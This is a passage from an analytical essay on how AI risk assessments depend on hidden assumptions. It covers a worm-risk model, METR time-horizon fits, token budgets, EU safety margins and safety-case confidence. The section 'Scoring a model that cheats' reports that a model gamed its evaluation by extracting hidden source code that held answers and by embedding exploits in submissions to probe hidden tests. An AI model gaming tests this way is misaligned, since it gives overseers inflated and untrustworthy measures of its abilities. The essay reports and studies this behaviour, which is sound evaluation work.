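The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline value, possibly because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every capability level. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38. An expert with a low correlation may be ignoring colleagues' disagreement, but the correlation doesn't measure accuracy, since the whole group could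 be wrong.

### A model of computer worms

A second model has fewer parameters and covers only one kind of attack. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. They consider only worms that damage data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of harm, respectively, in 2017.

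They divide potential attackers into five classes, from individual hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they estimate its capability (the chance that its members could launch such a worm) and its willingness (the chance that at least one member would do so in a given year if able). The expected damage per year from the first large attack is then

(1 − the chance that no class attacks) × damage from an attack

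where the chance that a class attacks is its capability times its willingness.

The AI scenario assumes that a study finds AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop, within three months, the most powerful type of exploit, a tool for breaking into widely used software. Halstead and Righetti conclude that this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage, with wide uncertainty.

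They leave open whether the added yearly damage is acceptable, and note that existing thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, uses $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. The added yearly damage reaches SB 53's threshold but is far below OpenAI's. However, "could cause" might instead refer to a single very bad attack, in which case whether the damage crosses OpenAI's threshold depends on the upper end of the damage range.

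### One damage range for everyone

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters about capability and willingness. They set the damage parameter themselves instead of asking respondents, because they thought it depended more on economics than on knowledge of cybersecurity. They combined every respondent's answers with the same range, $1 billion to $150 billion.

The evidence on damage varies much more than that. Halstead and Righetti estimated what the worst versions of the 2017 worms might have cost at the time:

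| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| Let WannaCry spread for another 2 to 13 hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| Apply Ukraine's reported loss from NotPetya, 0.5% of its economy, to the whole world | $408 billion |
| Replace 5% of the world's computers | $25 billion |
| Use three scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The first method assumes that infections double every 1.2 hours and that damage grows in proportion, so six more hours of spread multiplies the damage by 32. Halstead and Righetti think this exaggerates the upper end, because defenders would respond and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. The third method's estimate is too low because it counts only the cost of hardware. They settle on about $100 billion for a worst case in 2017, and add that security has improved since.

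A range of $1 billion to $150 billion in damage is defensible if the model does not specify whether the attack is a worst case. If this is the 90% range of a lognormal distribution, the median is about $12 billion, close to the damage from NotPetya. The mean is about $39 billion, and about 8% of attacks would cause more than $100 billion in damage.

But using one damage range for every respondent hides a large part of the disagreement. Applying the formula for products to Halstead and Righetti's own ranges for states such as North Korea and Iran shows that damage accounts for about 78% of the variance on the logarithmic scale, capability for 19% and willingness for 3%. Nobody in the survey estimated damage, the largest contributor to the uncertainty, so respondents' results differ only because of their estimates of capability and willingness.

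Using a single range also means assuming that damage doesn't depend on the attacker. Halstead and Righetti give reasons to doubt this. The makers of NotPetya were targeting Ukraine, while a lone hacker or terrorist group might want to do as much harm as possible. AI could also help such attackers avoid the mistakes that limited earlier worms. A model with a separate damage range for each class of attacker would show whether these differences affect the results.

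When Halstead and Righetti replaced the lognormal distributions with beta distributions, median damages usually changed by less than 20%. This suggests that the medians don't depend much on which of the two distributions is used. It is weaker evidence about the means, which depend much more on the tails, and it doesn't test the endpoints of the assumed ranges. For example, changing the damage range to $25–400 billion would multiply its median by eight.

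### The same total from different attackers

Halstead and Righetti say that their own estimates broadly agree with those of the median expert and the median superforecaster on the size of the risk, but not on who would cause it. The table shows a rough estimate of the annual chance of an attack without further AI progress, calculated by multiplying the published medians for capability and willingness.

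| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| Any attacker | 4% | 38% | 26% |

(Lone hackers add almost nothing in any column.)

The experts and superforecasters have fairly similar totals for opposite reasons. The experts gave a 35% chance that at least one of the most capable states would be willing to launch such a worm, while the superforecasters gave 5%. But the superforecasters gave criminal and terrorist groups a much higher chance of being both able and willing than the experts did. A government that saw only the totals wouldn't know whether to concentrate on diplomacy or policing.

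Halstead and Righetti's own total is about a ninth of the experts', so the two agree only in a loose sense. They appear to agree partly because the shared damage range spans a factor of 150, which gives every estimate of expected damage a wide interval, and the intervals overlap. Halstead and Righetti's dataset of major worm attacks supports their lower figure, since it contains no comparable attack from 2018 to 2023. The probability of six years without one would be about 6% with the experts' total, 17% with the superforecasters' and 77% with Halstead and Righetti's.

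Even so, their ranges for willingness look too narrow. They say they have low confidence in their estimates for criminal groups and both groups of states, but they give 90% ranges of 2% to 5% for criminal groups and for states such as North Korea. The median expert answered 60% for criminal groups and 57% for those states. Extending the range for those states to 57% would raise willingness's share of the variance in the calculation above from 3% to 26%, even with the wide range for damage.

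Some of the agreement on capability isn't independent, because Halstead and Righetti moved their estimates towards the survey's where the evidence was ambiguous. The survey respondents had read a short version of the report without its estimates, and their medians for criminal groups' willingness were 15 to 22 times Halstead and Righetti's. In the earlier study of biological risk, the reviewers had seen Righetti's numbers, and their medians were close to his. The subjects are different, so this doesn't prove that the biological reviewers were anchored by his numbers, but it is what we would expect if they were.

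### Direct estimates ten times the historical rate

Halstead and Righetti also asked respondents to estimate total expected damage without using the model. The baseline estimates were $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The historical rate is about $1 billion a year, but this depends on the period chosen. Spreading the $11 billion from the two attacks in 2017 over the 26 years of the dataset would give less than half a billion a year.

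The authors discount the direct estimates, and the limitations they list for the survey give good reason to. The questions concerned rare events and hypothetical test results. Many will never have a known answer, so respondents had no expectation of being scored to keep them careful. They also couldn't discuss their answers with one another. The survey was small, with 21 respondents in the first wave and 17 in the second, only four of them experts, so one person could move the experts' median a long way.

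History alone can't show that the direct estimates are wrong. A 5% yearly chance of a $200 billion attack would add $10 billion to the expected annual damage, yet there would still be about a 26% chance of no such attack in 26 years. But a respondent who gives only a total doesn't reveal whether they had a rare catastrophe in mind or found it hard to imagine a small number.

The estimated proportional increase due to AI may be more reliable than the baseline estimate. Respondents' median expected damage rose two- to fivefold in the AI scenario, and their median probability of an attack causing at least $10 billion in damage roughly tripled. Someone who overestimates damage by the same factor with and without AI will still get the ratio right, but the extra damage in dollars depends on the baseline. A threefold rise from $12 billion adds $24 billion a year, while a threefold rise from $1 billion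 adds $2 billion. Only the $2 billion increase falls within the model's range of $1 billion to $10 billion.

The survey ran from July 2025 to January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which Halstead and Righetti describe as a dramatic improvement in AI's ability to develop exploits. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. They didn't think AI had reached that level when they wrote, because Anthropic hadn't publicly released a version without strong safeguards, but they found it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it. The conditional estimates may still be useful, but a baseline that assumes no progress after 2025 is already out of date.

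### Many narrow questions or a few broad ones

SaferAI and GovAI both break a risk into parts, but they differ on how finely to do so. SaferAI argues that publishing specific numbers for each parameter lets experts find where they disagree. The worm survey supports this, because only its separate questions about each class of attacker showed that experts and superforecasters were worried about different attackers.

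Halstead and Righetti accept that advantage but warn against using too many parameters. Adding parameters makes it more likely that some are correlated, which can amplify errors. It also requires the modeller to make more choices that outsiders find hard to examine. Halstead and Righetti cite evidence from forecasting that simple models usually do at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse. They asked direct questions about the total to allow for doubts about the model itself.

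Halstead and Righetti's own model shows how much disagreement a model's structure can hide. For simplicity, it assumes that all attackers in a class have the same capability, but the AI scenario describes a class in which only a quarter can develop the exploits. Halstead and Righetti give hackers in this class an 8% chance of managing the rest of the work, and they put the chance that at least one would be willing at 85%. Taken literally, the formula multiplies 25%, 8% and 85% to give a 1.7% chance of an attack per year. But if 100 of these hackers are willing, and each independently has a 2% chance (25% of 8%) of being able to attack, the chance that at least one could is 87%.

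The true figure is probably between these, because if AI can guide one hacker through the work, it can probably guide others. The difference between the figures comes from the formula, so no range for any of the three parameters would reveal it. The authors write that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

The SaferAI team partly answers the criticism that detailed models hide their assumptions. A Bayesian network shows the links between its parameters, so a critic can see which ones are missing and add them. The team also limited how detailed its models are. It decided against modelling every possible path through a typical computer network because data are sparse at that level and experts might have to make an impossible number of estimates. Its models have at most 14 steps, and each probability covers every use of a given tactic in an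 attack.

The team acknowledges that this limit has a drawback. An expert must imagine how often attackers would use the tactic, allow for later uses being easier than the first, and combine this into one number. Two experts could give the same 40% while picturing quite different attacks. The team suggests breaking these questions down further, which would make them clearer but add to the correlations and modelling choices that Halstead and Righetti warn about.

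Showing a model's structure also helps only if someone tries a different one. When a simulation varies every parameter within one network, its results still leave out uncertainty about the network itself. Halstead and Righetti's direct questions partly test their structure, but they didn't ask about damage separately, and their respondents never discussed the gap between the two sets of results. SaferAI's human experts did discuss their answers, but they were estimating parameters for a model that SaferAI had already built.

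## Test settings that act as assumed parameters

The models of biological and cyber misuse start from a test result, such as the hardest hacking puzzle an AI system can solve, and put ranges on what follows from it, but usually not on the result itself. Whoever ran the test chose how much computing the AI system could use, how many attempts it got, which tools it had, which tasks to include and what counted as success. An assessor who takes the score as given is treating these settings as parameters fixed at one value, so a sensitivity analysis attributes none of the uncertainty to them, however much they matter.

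### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measurement of this kind. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that an AI system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the system can do, not how long the system can work alone. One of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), says that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

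According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers

1. collect tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically;
2. pay skilled people to do the tasks, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length;
3. have the AI system attempt each task several times with a chosen set of tools, up to a limit on time and on tokens (the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes); and
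4. fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6. On the same curve, the 90% horizon is 18 minutes. For a reader who needs a system to be right nine times out of ten, the relevant figure is therefore 40 times smaller than the headline 50% horizon.

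Horizons scale in proportion to the human times because only the ratio t/h appears in the formula. If every task took people half as long as METR assumed, every horizon would halve, while the slopes and the rate of growth would stay the same. METR thinks its times are probably longer than professionals would need in their own jobs, because the people it hired had no prior knowledge of the projects. Counting only successful attempts may make the times too short, since the people who gave up would presumably have needed longer.

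The evidence is also thinnest for the longest tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the current suite, 31 take eight hours or more. When METR (2026) released the suite, it had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

### What moved when METR changed its assumptions

METR (2026) published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* in March 2026, after a mistake was discovered in the fitting procedure. The procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, a common way to stabilise a statistical model, and this made all the curves slightly too shallow. Most of the tasks are shorter than a very capable system's horizon, and a shallower curve through its results on those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. Removing the penalty on 3 March cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had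 less effect on those of earlier models.

METR then varied other choices. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time and was the most sensitive to these choices.

| Assumption | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 hours | about 70 minutes |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counts as a success | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
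| All AI models share one slope | about 8.3 hours | about 95 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours | about 50 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for errors | 5.3 hours | 61 minutes |

Oddly, the second row shows that giving the system credit for easy tasks it had failed lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the success rate it predicts on long tasks. When METR removed the failures, the curve became steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length.

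The curve in the third row, which has one slope shared by all models, deserves more weight than the others METR tried because it predicted best on both of METR's measures. METR tested each curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family.

The fall in the private-task row comes almost entirely from a few public tasks in AI research engineering. Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of them. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can move a result. The adjustment for errors in the human times is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of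 four. To estimate the effect of these errors, METR simulated adding more error and extrapolated back to none. It couldn't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%.

METR calculates its published confidence intervals by resampling the tasks and attempts, and they often extend a factor of two in each direction. They therefore cover the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty, but not errors in the curve or the human times. METR notes that reasonable alternatives mostly stay inside the intervals, which is reassuring about any single choice. But the alternatives mostly lower the 50% horizon, which suggests that the estimate is too high as well as imprecise. Combining two of them, as in the last row, lowers the horizon by a factor of 2.2, slightly more than the typical interval allows.

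This uncertainty does not account for work unlike METR's tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and found that AI agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer checked it against fixed tests. A risk model that uses a software horizon to represent skill at planning an attack assumes that neither the type of work nor the scoring method makes a difference.

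### Scoring a model that cheats

The scoring rule can matter more than all the choices in the table. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set of tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

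METR reported the 50% horizon under three ways of treating these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder, a news site, reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long.

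The best rule for scoring cheating depends on what the assessor wants to know. Someone estimating how much research the model could automate has good reason to count cheating as failure, since cheating does not advance research. But that rule may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Someone worried about hacking might regard some of the exploits as evidence of hacking skill, although breaking a test environment isn't the same as breaking into a well-defended company. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating depends partly on the test settings.

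### Token budgets

Limits on computing can hide a model's abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates 80% time horizons for narrow hacking tasks and originally allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the limit to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

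Under the lower token limit, AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months at that rate. Raising only the token limit could therefore show as much apparent progress as keeping it fixed and waiting about 13 months for better models.

Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so the higher limit also made the trend for models released over the past year about 60% steeper. A low limit affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an AI agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time the task takes a human, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

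The 14-hour estimate seems to extrapolate beyond the tasks, since the longest task in the hacking suite takes 12 hours, according to an earlier post by AISI. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI said it kept the lower limit because, without it, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. With that limit, the measured horizon underestimates what someone with a larger budget could do.

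Extra tokens help more on some evaluations than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the AISI paper behind some of these results, compared performance at the token budgets typical of published evaluations and at larger ones. The gains below are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
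|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The three small gains support different conclusions. On HealthBench, the budget rose more than 600-fold with almost no effect, which is good evidence that extra tokens are of little use there, at least with these methods. On the two software benchmarks, the typical budget was already large and rose less than twofold. AISI's blog post reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but it starts from 1 million tokens. Both results can be correct. They differ because they use different starting points, just as the swing in a one-at-a-time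 analysis depends on the endpoints. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, since it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

### Attempts and feedback

If attempts are independent, a system that solves a task 10% of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. Which figure a risk model should use depends on whether the attacker can try again and can recognise a success.

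McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers within one run and counted the run as a success if any answer was correct. In half the runs, they told the models after each submission whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission raised the success rate by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. On most benchmarks, scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results, because models sometimes found a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

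Testing with feedback is realistic for some attacks. A hacker who runs an exploit usually finds out quickly whether it worked. In a biology laboratory, a failed step may take days to show up, and its cause may stay unclear. Applying the same feedback rule to both threats would probably overstate AI's help in the laboratory or understate its help to hackers.

### From a measurement to a capability threshold

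Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model's 80% horizon on hacking tasks reaches eight hours. AISI's most capable models would be below the threshold with 2.5 million tokens and above it with 50 million. If the horizon rises as a power of the number of tokens between those budgets, it reaches eight hours at about 21 million tokens, which is the break-even value for this test setting. The developer and its critics can then discuss whether the attackers they have in mind could pay for 21 million tokens per task. The answer may change even without a new model, because token prices tend to fall.

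In the system cards and risk reports that document their models' abilities and dangers, developers can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that they can't rule it out. If they state a range for their estimate, these verdicts mean that the range lies entirely above the threshold, entirely below it, or on both sides. Without a range, a reader can't tell whether "cannot rule out" means a 3% chance or a 60% chance.

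In METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the range supports the verdict. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Even the upper end of the range is under six hours, far shorter than the projects that would amount to automating AI research. METR also had other reasons for its conclusion, including the absence of worrying changes in how OpenAI had built the model.

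For GPT-5.6 Sol, the intervals could not settle whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, because the answer depended on how cheating was scored. Suppose the threshold were a 40-hour horizon and the intervals were read as probabilities. Under the standard scoring rule, there would be about a 2.5% chance that the model had crossed it. With the cheating discarded, it would be more likely than not. METR nevertheless concluded that the model didn't meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

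That conclusion is plausible, and METR was right not to base it on a measurement it considered unreliable. However, it is harder to check than the earlier one, because outsiders can't repeat the judgement without the scores. METR also says that OpenAI had to review and approve the post. It reports that this didn't change its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

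### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose AI can follow a voluntary European Union code to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

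Developers who sign the code commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they don't have to use numbers. They may report a score such as "moderate", a matrix, or a probability distribution. One example in the code gives a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, developers define and justify measurable tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached.

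They must also apply a safety margin to allow for uncertainties such as improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people might get around. The code gives no size or formula for the margin.

Because the code doesn't specify the size of the margin, the same measurement can pass or fail. Suppose a tier starts at a 40-hour horizon and a developer measures 10 hours. The developer passes with a margin of a factor of two, which would cover METR's typical uncertainty about the choice of tasks. It fails with a factor of seven, which is how far the larger token budget moved AISI's estimate. In either case, the developer could say it had applied a margin. A fixed number might have been worse, though, because the right margin depends on how thoroughly the developer tested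 the model. A developer that had already used very large token budgets would need less allowance for missed abilities.

The reporting rules may do more than the margin to expose assumptions. Developers send the EU's AI Office a report that explains the margins they used, how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how they assumed people would use it. The report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer could meet that requirement with break-even values, such as by stating that its conclusion assumes attackers use fewer than 21 million tokens per task. The code's examples of grounds for updating the report include increased computing at the time of use.

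The code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only when that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore see assumptions that outside researchers can't.

### How much confidence a safety case needs

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examine safety cases, a more formal way to get from evidence to a verdict. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". They ask how confident a decision maker should be in the conclusion of an inability argument, which holds that the system isn't capable of causing the harm.

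A safety claim is separate from the confidence in it. A weather forecaster might predict sunshine and add that such forecasts are right 95% of the time. Similarly, a developer could make the strong claim that a system poses no cyber risk, but have limited confidence in it. The developer could instead claim that the probability of damage above some amount is no more than some percentage, and defend this weaker claim with higher confidence. The weaker claim also has the advantage of making the threshold and the probability explicit.

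Barrett and colleagues used two methods to combine probabilities in a small part of the argument. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Under either method, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion. The first method multiplies the seven confidences (0.993⁷ is about 0.95), and the second adds the 0.7% doubt about each component, for a total doubt of about 5%. If the developer were only 95% confident in each component, multiplying would give about 70% confidence in the conclusion.

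They expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach, particularly for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components. Test settings are one source of difficulty, because an argument from inability holds only if the token budget was large enough, the tasks resembled real attacks, and the scoring was right. If the developer is 90% confident that the budget was large enough, it can't be more than 90% confident in the whole argument, however good the other evidence is.

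The result depends on the structure of the argument. Barrett and colleagues point out that several different arguments for the same claim might help, because the claim could survive if one failed. For example, a developer could test a model's abilities and also show that its safeguards block misuse. This would help less if the same mistake, such as underestimating the model, weakened both arguments.

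To estimate the probabilities of individual components, the paper proposes a version of the Delphi method in which language models replace the experts. Its main advantage is that others can repeat the procedure and read the reasoning. But a repeatable answer can still be overconfident, as the tests of language models' intervals showed, and an error of a few percentage points matters when the target is 99.3%. The proposal to bring in outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws seems more useful. Barrett and colleagues suggest prioritizing doubts by how much they affect the conclusion, how likely they are to be justified, and how much effort they would take to resolve. They also found that trying to quantify confidence can improve a safety case even when the final number isn't credible.

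### A requirement cut from three years to one

Forecasters who use time horizons have to assume how long a horizon a system needs to do a particular job. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

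One reason was that Kokotajlo had lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Nobody can measure this requirement, since no such system exists. He attributed the change to how impressive he found Opus 4.6.

At the same time, the group switched to METR's newer suite of tasks, added data from three new models, and shortened its estimate of how long the horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo's estimate went from 5.5 months to 4. The update doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

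If the 80% horizon starts at 70 minutes and keeps doubling at a constant rate, it reaches one year, counted as 2,000 working hours, after about 10.7 doublings and three years after about 12.3.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 68 months | 49 months |
| One year | 59 months | 43 months |

Together, the two changes save about 25 months. The lower requirement accounts for 6 to 9 of them, depending on which change is applied first, and the faster doubling accounts for the rest. So the cut from three years to one probably explains a minority of the shift. The group's actual model is more complicated and gives earlier dates, partly because each doubling in it can take less time than the last. If doublings do get faster, skipping the final ones would save even less time.

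The forecast by Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland supports the same conclusion. His median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid 2030, although the update mentions no change in his requirement. His doubling time fell from 5.5 to 4.5 months.

Opus 4.6 affected Kokotajlo's forecast in two ways, as a data point in the trend and as the reason for the lower requirement. This isn't necessarily double counting, because a model can both extend a trend and change someone's mind about how far the trend has to go. But if Opus 4.6 turned out to be less useful than it seemed, both changes would lose some support.

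A different assumption in the same model has a much larger effect. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures model and singles out the one that determines whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Changing that parameter alone could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Lowering the requirement moves it by only a few months, so anyone with time to question only one assumption in the forecast should start with the speed of future doublings.
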